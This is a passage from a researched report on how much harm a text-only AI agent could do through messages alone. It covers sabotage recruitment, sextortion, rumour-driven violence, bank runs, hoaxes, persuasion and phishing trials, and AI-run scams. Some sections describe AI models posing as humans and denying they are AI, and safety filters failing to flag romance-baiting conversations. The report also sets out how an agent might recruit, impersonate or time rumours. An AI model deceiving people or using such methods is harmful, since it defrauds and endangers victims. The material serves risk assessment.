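| Lying about the client or the target | Level 1 with people who write to it, otherwise level 2 |
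| Getting one act done for a promise of pay | Level 2, if the recruit trusts the promise and covers the costs |
| Building trust with small paid tasks | Level 3 |
| Paying for reconnaissance, vehicles or couriers | Level 3, or a recruit who pays |
| Meeting, training or sheltering recruits | A human intermediary, at any level |

An agent at level 2 could almost have arranged the London fire. The men provided their own car and petrol, and as far as the court could tell, Mensah had not been paid anything when they set the fire. An agent with no money could have made the same promise of payment. But it is unclear when Earl received his €5,000 or whether he would have acted without it. He also believed he was dealing with Wagner, which could plausibly pay, so an agent would have had to impersonate an organisation of that kind.

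An agent that never pays would struggle to use the same people again. Reeves and Mensah kept talking to Earl about the Mayfair attacks after the first fee did not arrive. But Reeves said he was only stringing Earl along, and the judge accepted that Reeves may have been trying to get the money he thought he was owed. Recruits who feel cheated can also warn others. Participants in RUSI's workshop wanted public campaigns to tell potential saboteurs that handlers often don't pay and won't protect them. Such a campaign would hurt an agent at level 2 more than an agent that could prove it had paid people before.

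An agent with money could copy the usual pattern of giving recruits small tasks and then larger ones. RUSI describes three saboteurs who each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker. A level 3 agent could send such payments across borders as easily as the broker did, but the recruit would still have to turn them into cash. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager who got about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland, had to travel there from Denmark to cash it. Payments also leave a trail, and investigators linked the three saboteurs' money to one source because the broker had reused a wallet.

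Some of Russia's advantages would be harder for an agent to buy. The Moscow Times' *Lithuania blames Russian military intelligence for IKEA arson attack* (2025) reports that one suspect agreed to the attacks at a secret meeting in Warsaw, and that a series of intermediaries connected the perpetrators to organisers in Russia. A group of Serbs who left pigs' heads outside mosques around Paris had reportedly trained in Serbia. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war. The men who bombed the Polish railway escaped to Belarus, and several criminals disappeared from Russian wanted lists before turning up in Europe as saboteurs. An agent could pay someone to hold a meeting or run a training session, but it could not offer refuge in another country or clear a criminal record. Each extra intermediary could also steal the money or go to the police.

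Nobody has published how many of the 151 incidents relied on this kind of help, so they shouldn't all be counted as damage that messages and money could have caused. At least the London fire should be, because it needed neither a courier nor a visit from a Russian officer.

Most of the agents in these cases had no clear commitment to Russia, so there are far more possible recruits than believers. But about a quarter had criminal records, and Earl was already selling cocaine wholesale. A stranger with money, or a believable promise of it, can apparently persuade people by message to commit sabotage for a cause they don't share, provided that they are already willing to break the law or desperate enough to start.

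Handlers who recruit so widely know little about the people they hire. When some of RUSI's workshop participants posed as recruits on Telegram, the recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or basic personal details before offering a list of tasks to choose from. Police officers could answer such offers too, as FBI informants did with the planners' recruits. An AI could question applicants for longer and compare their answers, but it could still judge them only by their messages.

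## Coercion, rumours and false alarms

Threats, rumours and hoaxes work without a recruit who is willing to commit a crime, unlike the plots run by Islamic State's planners and Russia's handlers. A threat harms the person who receives it, while people who act on a rumour or a hoax often believe they are protecting their children, their savings or the public.

### Threats against individuals

In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, and referred more than 5,700 of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children because they involved minors. Losses in the about 64,000 reports that the FBI breaks down by age group came to $44 million, or roughly $700 per report. Victims under 20 lost about $115 on average, and those aged 60 or over lost about $2,400.

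Sextortion accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI, but its worst harm is the suicide of victims. American investigators linked at least 20 suicides to the financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. They learned of at least 12,600 victims in that period, mostly boys, so there was about one known death for every 630 known victims. The true rate is uncertain because many victims tell nobody and a family may never learn that threats preceded a death.

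There may be very little time to help a victim. In March 2022 Jordan DeMay, a 17-year-old in Michigan, died within hours of first hearing from Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, two brothers in Nigeria who threatened him and had more than 100 other victims. The brothers pleaded guilty to conspiring to sexually exploit minors, and in 2024 an American judge sentenced each to 17 and a half years in prison.

Most sextortion depends on real images, which a text-only agent could neither receive nor send. But the FBI notes that the first contact is sometimes a threat from someone who only claims to have an image. An agent could make the same claim, though it would probably frighten fewer people than a threat backed by a real image. The sender also can't control whether the victim tells a parent or friend, who can often make the threat much less effective.

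Unlike criminals who want money, who gain nothing from a victim's death, members of 764, a network of online groups that began in 2021, want the harm itself. The Justice Department describes them as nihilistic violent extremists who blackmail vulnerable people, including minors, into self-harm, sexual acts and cruelty to animals, and groom some of them to attack others. *Prosecuting 764*, by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, cites a March 2026 open letter in which the FBI expressed concern about a sharp increase in the network's activity.

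Courts have begun to impose very long sentences on members of 764, a violent extremist network. Alexis Chavez of San Antonio, who led an offshoot called 8884, was sentenced to 40 years. To gain notoriety within the network, he coerced several girls into harming themselves, according to CyberScoop's *764 splinter group leader sentenced to 40 years in jail*. The Miami Herald reports that he pleaded guilty to racketeering and child pornography offences. Another member pleaded guilty to exploiting girls inside and outside the United States over the course of a year, according to MCAC's *Violent Extremist Network “764” Member Pleads Guilty to Sexually Exploiting Minors*. In October 2025 prosecutors brought terrorism charges against an alleged member for the first time, according to Levine (2025), *DOJ, in a first, brings terrorism charge against alleged member of 764*.

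There seems to be no official count of deaths caused by the network. In Hamburg, prosecutors accused a young man of murder over the suicide of a 13-year-old American boy, arguing that he had killed the boy by making him take his own life. The evidence that the network has caused attacks on other people is weaker. In May 2026 two teenagers killed three people at an Islamic centre in San Diego and then themselves. The Miami Herald reports that a wish for fame in such a group appeared to be a driving factor, but the killers never stood trial, and seeking a group's approval is different from acting under blackmail.

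Members of 764 choose their victims and pressure them for weeks or months, so they control more of the outcome than most people who cause harm by message. They also use images and live video, and the group rewards them for the results. A text-only agent would have only the written messages. Both kinds of coercion work largely because the victim is afraid and isolated.

### Rumours before mob violence

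In 2017 and 2018, WhatsApp messages warned people in many parts of India that strangers were abducting children. Mobs then killed people they wrongly suspected. The Pulitzer Center reports that the authorities kept no official tally, but IndiaSpend journalists counted 33 deaths in 69 incidents between January 2017 and July 2018. The BBC verified at least 31 deaths over two years in *Social media rumours in India*. In the worst case, a crowd in the village of Rainpada killed five men.

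Some of the most effective messages were videos. In one, a man on a motorbike appears to snatch a child from the street. The video came from a Pakistani child-safety film, but somebody had cut the ending, which explained that the scene was staged. A debunker quoted in MPR News' *Fake news turns deadly in India* (2018) traced other footage to an unrelated incident in Guatemala. A text-only agent could write the warning but would need someone else to add a video.

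The messages also reached people who already had reason to worry. More than 120,000 Indian children were abducted or went missing in 2016, according to AFP's *When fake news sparks violence* (2018). Police found no substance to the rumours themselves. The Lowy Institute argues that WhatsApp is not the root cause, because vigilante violence had been rising since 2014. It counts another 29 deaths connected with protecting cows, which many Hindus consider sacred.

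Whoever first sent the rumours could not choose the village or the victims. WhatsApp had more than 200 million users in India at the time, and almost none of them attacked anyone. Like hiring untrained attackers, spreading rumours would suit only an agent that didn't care who was hurt. WhatsApp responded by limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five people or groups at a time.

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Within hours, posts on X gave him a false name and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name on X by the following afternoon. That evening a crowd in Southport attacked police and a mosque. Riots followed in other towns and cities, and some rioters tried to burn hotels that housed asylum seekers.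 Nobody died in the riots, but rioters injured about 300 police officers, and the policing alone cost about £28 million.

The timing suggests that the false name was only part of the cause. On 1 August a judge allowed the media to identify the attacker, who was born in Cardiff, yet the worst violence came over the following weekend. Some rioters may have missed or disbelieved the correction, but many were evidently angry about more than the attacker's identity. The police inspectorate for England and Wales later found no compelling evidence that any group had planned the disorder in advance. It pointed to deprivation, anger over migration, falling trust in institutions and the speed at which posts spread.

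Courts jailed several people for what they had written. Lucy Connolly received 31 months for a post, viewed 310,000 times, about setting fire to hotels. But her offence, stirring up racial hatred, doesn't require proof that anyone acted on the words, so her conviction is little evidence of their effect. The people who invented the false name had no control over the murders that made so many readers ready to believe it.

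### How much violence social media adds

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) found that when online hostility to refugees rose in Germany, attacks rose more in municipalities with many Facebook users than in similar ones with few. It measured hostility using posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD. The comparison was an attempt to separate the effect of posts from that of news, which often causes angry posts and attacks to rise together. Euronews reports that the data covered 3,335 incidents from January 2015 to early 2017, including 534 assaults and 225 arsons. About two-thirds of the incidents were damage to refugees' homes.

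This comparison alone can't establish the cause, because places with heavy Facebook use may differ in other ways. Fortune (2018) stressed that some of the findings were only correlations. Stronger evidence comes from internet and Facebook outages, which had nothing to do with refugees. During an outage, the link between online hostility and attacks disappeared. The link was also weaker when other big news distracted people, and posts about other subjects did not have the same effect.

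Müller and Schwarz told the New York Times that Facebook had generated about 10 per cent of the anti-refugee violence, according to Daily Kos. If that share applies to all 3,335 incidents, Facebook added more than 300 of them in about two years. However, the study can't isolate the effect of persuasion, because an outage removes everything on Facebook, including any messages that attackers use to organise. The estimate also covers posts and comments by very many people, so one sender's share would normally be tiny.

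Removing hateful posts may reduce online hostility only slightly. Germany required large platforms to delete such posts within 24 hours. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) links the law to a 4 per cent fall in the toxicity of far-right users' tweets about refugees.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Rumours can also make people withdraw their money from a bank. A bank lends or invests most of what its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If enough customers expect the others to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound before the rumour.

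Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Investors used private messages, calls and Twitter to urge start-ups to withdraw their money. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, according to Federal Reserve testimony quoted in Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank*. The bank expected even larger withdrawals on 10 March and could not pay them, so regulators closed it. They first estimated that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

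Officials have disagreed about how much social media contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review warned that social media can spread concern about a bank instantly, according to a summary by the law firm Shearman. In September 2026, the Fed's vice chair for supervision announced the first findings of an independent review (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). That review blames a "culture of risk aversion" among the Fed's own supervisors and plays down the role of online chatter, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. But its findings reassess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so they add little new evidence about why depositors left. The two explanations are also compatible,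 since poor supervision can leave a bank weak and online discussion can then speed up its collapse.

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tried to measure Twitter's contribution to the run by comparing banks according to how much people had discussed them on Twitter beforehand. Heavily discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run (6.6 points in an earlier draft). More discussion also predicted larger withdrawals at banks that were already vulnerable. Hour by hour, a burst of attention on Twitter predicted further stock losses, but a negative tone did not amplify the risk of a run.

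One crisis could be unusual, so Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, studied American banks from 2009 to 2022, before Silicon Valley Bank failed. They divided the banks into three groups by the number of tweets about them. When profits fell, withdrawals of less stable deposits responded 74 per cent more strongly at the banks with the most tweets than at those with the fewest. This figure compares how sensitive withdrawals were to falling profits, not how much money the banks lost. The difference appeared only when a bank was doing worse than normal, and it did not appear in stable deposits, which are mostly insured.

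Banks that attract tweets may differ in other ways from banks that don't, so Gam and colleagues compared banks that were otherwise similar. They also used Twitter's 2017 decision to double the permitted length of a tweet, which gave little-discussed banks more tweets for a reason unrelated to their finances. Those banks' deposits then became more sensitive to poor results. Attention mattered more than three times as much as negative sentiment. Both studies suggest that depositors react when they think others are watching the same bank. A text-only agent would therefore have to get very many people talking about a bank, and one alarming message would achieve little.

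### Why a bank failure is hard to cause on purpose

The best evidence on false rumours comes from the United States before federal deposit insurance. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Among the national banks, a typical run raised the chance of failure that year by 38 percentage points.

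Correia and colleagues also identified 53 runs that began with false information or confusion. In one, newspapers reported that the First National Bank of Minneapolis had stopped paying its depositors, but the bank in trouble was the First National Bank of Memphis. In another, a crowd gathered in Los Angeles to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and passers-by mistook it for a run. These mistaken runs raised the chance of failure by only 11 percentage points, and banks in the strongest third did not fail after such runs. A false rumour brought down a bank in Clovis, New Mexico, in 1924, but its depositors eventually recovered only 29 per cent of their money, which suggests that the bank was already deeply insolvent.

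Sound banks survived by paying out, borrowing from other banks or stopping withdrawals for a while. Deposit insurance now gives most customers less reason to run. But depositors can also withdraw money by phone in seconds, so a bank has less time to calm them than it had in 1924.

People seem to have tried this deliberately in Bulgaria. In June 2014, a week after regulators took control of one of the country's largest banks, text messages and emails warned that money in other banks was unsafe. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva ($550 million) from First Investment Bank in a single day. Police arrested several people on suspicion of spreading the rumours. The state arranged emergency credit, and the bank survived. Most of the withdrawn money was still in its owners' hands.

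A text-only agent trying to destroy a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would need to find one that was already weak, with mostly uninsured depositors who were in close contact with each other, and then write to them when they were already nervous. It could look for such a bank and wait for the right moment, but it could not cause the bond losses that weakened the bank. If the bank was going to fail anyway, the messages would only make it fail sooner and perhaps at greater cost.

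Share prices are easier to move than deposits, because traders react before anyone can check a story. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a former employee of a news-release service, emailed the service a false announcement that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned and that its profits were overstated. News agencies repeated it, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value within minutes. The share price recovered most of its loss the same day, after Emulex denied the story, but investors who had sold in the meantime lost about $110 million. Jakob already knew how the service handled announcements, which an outsider would have had to find out.

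### Hoaxes that set off an official response

A bomb threat can cause disruption without any existing panic, because schools, airports and police have procedures for responding to one. The sender can choose the target and the time, and the people in charge may evacuate even if they think the threat is probably false.

| Hoax | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pittsburgh, 2012 | Emails | More than 100 evacuations; over $300,000 in costs to the university |
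| Los Angeles schools, 2015 | Email | More than 900 schools closed for a day, at an estimated cost of $29 million |
| British schools, 2018 | Emails | More than 400 schools evacuated |
| Businesses and public buildings, mainly in North America, 2018 | Emails demanding $20,000 in Bitcoin | Evacuations in many cities; almost no money paid |
| House in Wichita, Kansas, 2017 | Phone call | Police killed a man |
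| Flight from London to San Francisco, 2018 | Phone calls | Authorities held the aircraft and its 295 passengers after landing |

The Los Angeles case shows how much the damage from a threat depends on the recipient's response. New York's school officials received a nearly identical email, judged it a hoax and kept their schools open. Los Angeles closed its schools less than two weeks after a terrorist attack in nearby San Bernardino had killed 14 people. The $29 million was mainly state funding tied to attendance, so it doesn't measure what parents lost by staying at home or pupils by missing lessons.

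George Duke-Cohan, a British teenager, sent the emails to British schools and made the calls about the flight. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison. His emails give a rare estimate of a compliance rate. More than 1 per cent of the schools he emailed evacuated, even assuming he wrote to all of the roughly 32,000 schools in the United Kingdom. That is at least twice the rate in the invented invoice fraud. Recipients of the emails that demanded Bitcoin were willing to leave a building but not to pay $20,000. This fits the prediction that people comply less often when the act demanded is more burdensome, though paying a criminal differs from evacuating in other ways too.

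Repeating a hoax makes it less believable. Indian airlines and airports received nearly 1,000 false threats in the first ten and a half months of 2024, about ten times as many as in all of 2023. In response, the authorities changed how they judge a threat's credibility so that fewer messages would disrupt flights. Repeated hoaxes also raise the risk that officials will dismiss a real warning.

Most deaths in hoax cases have followed phone calls. Tyler Barriss, calling from Los Angeles, reported an invented shooting and hostage-taking at a Wichita address he had been given during a quarrel between video game players. When Andrew Finch, who had no part in the quarrel, came to the door, an officer shot him dead. Barriss later received 20 years in prison. He supplied the address and the story, but the death also depended on a police officer's split-second mistake.

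Many American emergency centres now accept text messages, so a text-only agent could try to send them a false report. The dispatcher would probably try to call back, and the agent could not answer. The FBI received 4,826 complaints of threats of violence in 2025, with losses of $9.5 million, but its figures don't separate hoaxes from real threats or text from voice, so they don't show how common written hoaxes are.

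## Experiments on whether people do what an AI asks

Court records and fraud statistics leave out almost everyone who ignored or refused a message, so they rarely show how often people comply. Experimenters know how many people they approached, and they can compare an AI's messages with a person's. But they can't ask anyone to hand over their savings or set fire to a warehouse, so they have to make small, harmless requests. What the results show about damage depends on what those requests were.

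### Changing people's minds

The best comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in four studies. In three of the studies, people taking an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

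The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, even though the humans had good reasons to try hard. It raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour.

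| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This coaching did not clearly make them more persuasive.

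The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

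An agent that invents its facts might therefore persuade people just as well, at least when they don't check. But sending many arguments suits a policy debate better than fraud. The practice manager would find it odd if her builder sent 294 words of evidence for his new bank details, and she could check some of the claims against her own records.

Most of the change in opinion also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Such fading would hardly matter to a fraudster who needs a payment the same day, but an agent trying to build a movement would have to keep talking to its followers.

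These persuaders argued openly for a position. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation by giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in some conversations, telling it to use manipulative tactics. Some of the 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with the AI, while others read cards with similarly one-sided information. Participants could then act on their views, including with real money.

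The AI changed both beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied by subject and country. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. Most of the other AI persuasion experiments described here used only British or American participants, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

### From agreeing to acting

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured both whether people agreed with a petition and whether they signed it. An AI tried to get each person to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare, without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. The conversations lasted seven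 minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, which used newer models and mostly told them to use techniques for prompting action.

The first experiment also asked participants for more than a signature. They gave the campaign group an average of 8p more out of a bonus of between 50p and £4. They could also earn it money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the AI got them to click only 2.3 times more. The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty. The AI had a large effect on a choice that cost participants nothing, raising the share who left a donation with the group instead of switching it to another charity by 11.3 percentage points. These results use different scales, so they can't show how steeply compliance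 falls as requests become more demanding, but they fit the prediction that it does fall.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the weakest of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The strongest, at 23.7 points, was a strategy that could combine the other seven. Neither experiment showed a correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. However, the second comparison had only eight data points, all fairly close together on signing, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. An AI's record of changing opinions is clearly a poor guide to how often people will do what it asks, though these results don't show that opinions have no effect on action.

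The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Islamic State's planners similarly prompted sympathisers to act but rarely converted anyone. Finding people who already agree with it may therefore be more useful to a text-only agent than arguing well.

### Giving money away

In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI could also raise more money than professional canvassers. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had already raised more than £800,000. People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more.

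The AI raised more than the canvassers mainly because donors gave larger sums, and partly because more people gave. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. The canvassers had to type every message from scratch, which may have kept them from using some of their skill. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

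The AI's lead was much smaller in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), where participants read short posts instead of having a conversation. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each person saw six appeals for cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. An AI wrote half of the posts. Behavioural science students and graduates wrote the others in the first experiment, and ordinary people competing for a prize did so in the second.

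In the first experiment, each AI post received 14.2 per cent of the bonus on average, and each human post received 12.7 per cent. In the second, the figures were 13.3 and 10.5 per cent. The AI's lead was therefore worth less than a third of a cent per post. A limit of 280 characters prevented the AI from making many claims, which fits the explanation for its lead over the debaters. The AI also didn't compete against professional fundraisers.

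An AI's advantage over human writers can also disappear when the request is more demanding. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a randomised trial of messages encouraging people to get tested for bowel cancer. AI messages increased people's intention to take a simple stool test by 4 to 5 points more than material written by experts. They had no advantage for colonoscopy, an internal examination that takes much more time and preparation. A conversation with a chatbot worked no better than a single AI message. The trial measured only what people intended to do, so the effect on how many get tested may be smaller.

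### A week of friendly messages

These conversations were all too short to test the slow building of trust that romance-baiting depends on. Gressel and colleagues tried to imitate it in the week-long trial in which an AI got 46 per cent compliance and human operators 18 per cent. They recruited 32 volunteers from a university community and related networks, and 22 remained after ten dropped out.

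The volunteers believed they were getting to know two people on WhatsApp, but one was an AI. They agreed to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. The researchers' software split the AI's replies into short messages, added typing errors and delayed them by a few minutes.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Based on the percentages, about ten people installed the AI's app and about four installed the human's. With so few people, a handful of different decisions would have changed the result considerably. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some volunteers may simply have found the productivity app more useful.

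Other results make it more likely that the AI did win more trust. The volunteers gave it higher scores for emotional trust and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. One called its companionship "almost addictive". Another asked whether it was using AI to reply, but believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. The human partners had only six hours of training and took part as part of their normal work, so experienced scammers might have done better.

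Installing an unknown app is a realistic step in this kind of fraud, because many fake investment platforms are apps. But it takes a minute and costs nothing, and Gressel and colleagues warn that their figures don't predict how many people would lose money. Their interviews suggest another reason for caution. They spoke to 115 low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 managers, money launderers and others in more senior or specialist roles. The workers described copying and pasting from scripts, and in one operation 87 per cent of staff did conversational work that an AI could plausibly take over.

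All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards used ChatGPT in their daily work, but none described an AI running a whole scam. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Syndicates also kept the final stage for senior staff because one mistake could waste weeks of preparation. The trial therefore tested the part of the scam that junior workers do, and the AI's ability to persuade someone to hand over their savings remains untested.

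### Whether safety filters notice

Gressel and colleagues also checked whether AI companies' safeguards would interrupt such a conversation. They told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then asked each one in five ways whether it was an AI, repeating every question 20 times. None of the replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

They then ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days, through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the filters identified any of the conversations as a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent, but for the wrong reasons. For example, it classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

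Meta's filter caught 97.6 per cent of invented tax scams, which typically contained urgent threats. It missed the romance-baiting conversations because they looked like ordinary friendship. Another AI wrote these conversations, and they ended before anyone asked for money. A filter might still catch the final stage, but by then the scammer would already have the victim's trust.

### Clicking on a link in an email

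In phishing, a criminal sends a message that seems to come from a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or enter a password. Phishing trials can be more realistic than chat experiments because recipients read or ignore the emails alongside their normal mail.

The early trials were small. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules. In a 2024 trial, an AI researched each target and wrote a personal email without human help, and it did as well as human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues later published this trial in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026).

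Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 staff at a German university. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote an email, for about three cents per person. For 100 of the staff, a senior researcher did this work by hand instead, spending seven minutes on each.

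| Trial | People | Clicks on AI emails | Clicks on expert human emails | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | 4% of emails, 11% of people | Not tested | Not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% by AI, 4.1% by a human |

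The trials in the table used different people, emails and models, so their results don't show that AI has become worse at phishing. In the Californian trial, Meta's models wrote 8 of the 12 successful emails, while emails from DeepSeek and GPT got no clicks. The German university had warned its staff to expect test emails, and Czybik and colleagues used small models that could run on their own hardware. A better model and unsuspecting recipients would probably have produced more clicks. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have increased clicks but probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

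Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising an email with AI almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison exaggerates the benefit. The personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among smaller groups with information online, between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent clicked on the generic emails. Personalisation probably still helped, but by less than a factor of three. People with the most material online clicked on the AI's personalised emails about half as often as the others, perhaps because the AI paraphrased long profiles until few personal details remained.

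A click is also only one step towards damage. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) covers a much larger set of ordinary phishing tests, in which 19,341 employees received 192,840 emails between 2016 and 2020. They clicked on 12.5 per cent of the emails, but entered their login details in only 3.0 per cent of the cases where the test asked for them. If the same ratio applied to the German trial, about 2.4 per cent of the people who got a personalised AI email would have given away a password. A text-only agent would also need somebody to run the web page that collected the passwords and somebody to log in with them.

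Asking people how they would react gives a much higher figure. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) rated AI-written phishing emails and chose "open link" in 36.9 per cent of their answers. They may have been more willing to choose that option because it could not harm them, so surveys like this are a poor substitute for trials with real inboxes.

### Requests that would cost something

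None of these researchers asked participants to commit a crime, endanger anyone or spend their own savings. In the petition and charity studies, participants could give away at most £4, which the researchers had just given them. Most participants in the chat studies were also paid for their attention, whereas many people would never reply to a stranger's first message.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests therefore mostly holds. The AI's win over the canvassers is only weak evidence against it, because donating at most £1 to a respected charity is a very small sacrifice, and many people are glad to make it.

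Older experiments on obedience tested much more serious requests, though with human authorities. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited 40 men for what they thought was a study of learning at Yale University. As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains, each volunteer acted as a "teacher", while hired actors played the experimenter and the "learner". The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Twenty-six of the 40 men continued through all 30 shock levels, and *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) uses this result as a benchmark for simulated participants.

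In Milgram's original experiment, the experimenter stood in the same room as the volunteers, wore a laboratory coat and had the prestige of Yale behind him. In a later version he gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and told him they were following instructions. A text-only agent would face the same problem, because it has to rely on people's reports of what they did. Some of Milgram's volunteers also doubted that the shocks were real, so even the original result may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone.

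People may be more willing to do something dangerous if it looks like part of their job. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a caller posing as a doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses, who didn't know him, and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of them prepared to give it before an observer stopped them. When other researchers repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply.

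The nurses who obeyed did not want to harm anyone, but the order came from someone whose instructions they normally followed. An agent posing as a doctor or manager could exploit the same habit in writing, although a written order might give the recipient more time to check it. The 1977 result suggests that knowing the task and having a colleague to ask can protect people well, even when the request seems to come from an authority.

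## AI systems observed deceiving, directing and hiring people

Researchers can make only small requests of volunteers, but criminals don't have that limit. Outside the laboratory, AI systems have deceived people for money, put pressure on strangers, hired workers and encouraged users who were planning something dangerous. In most of these cases the AI could do more than write, or people did what it could not, so the results don't apply directly to a text-only agent.

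### Scams run with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and, in April 2026, was using Claude, Anthropic's own model, to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 fake personas chatted with at least 25,000 real people.

The apps targeted Americans and were advertised as fully human. Users swiped through profiles without knowing that Claude ran about three-quarters of them. After a limited number of messages, they had to buy coins to send more. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

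The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to appear on live video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do. This reassured users who had begun to have doubts. The workers had to write very little, because a smaller AI model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

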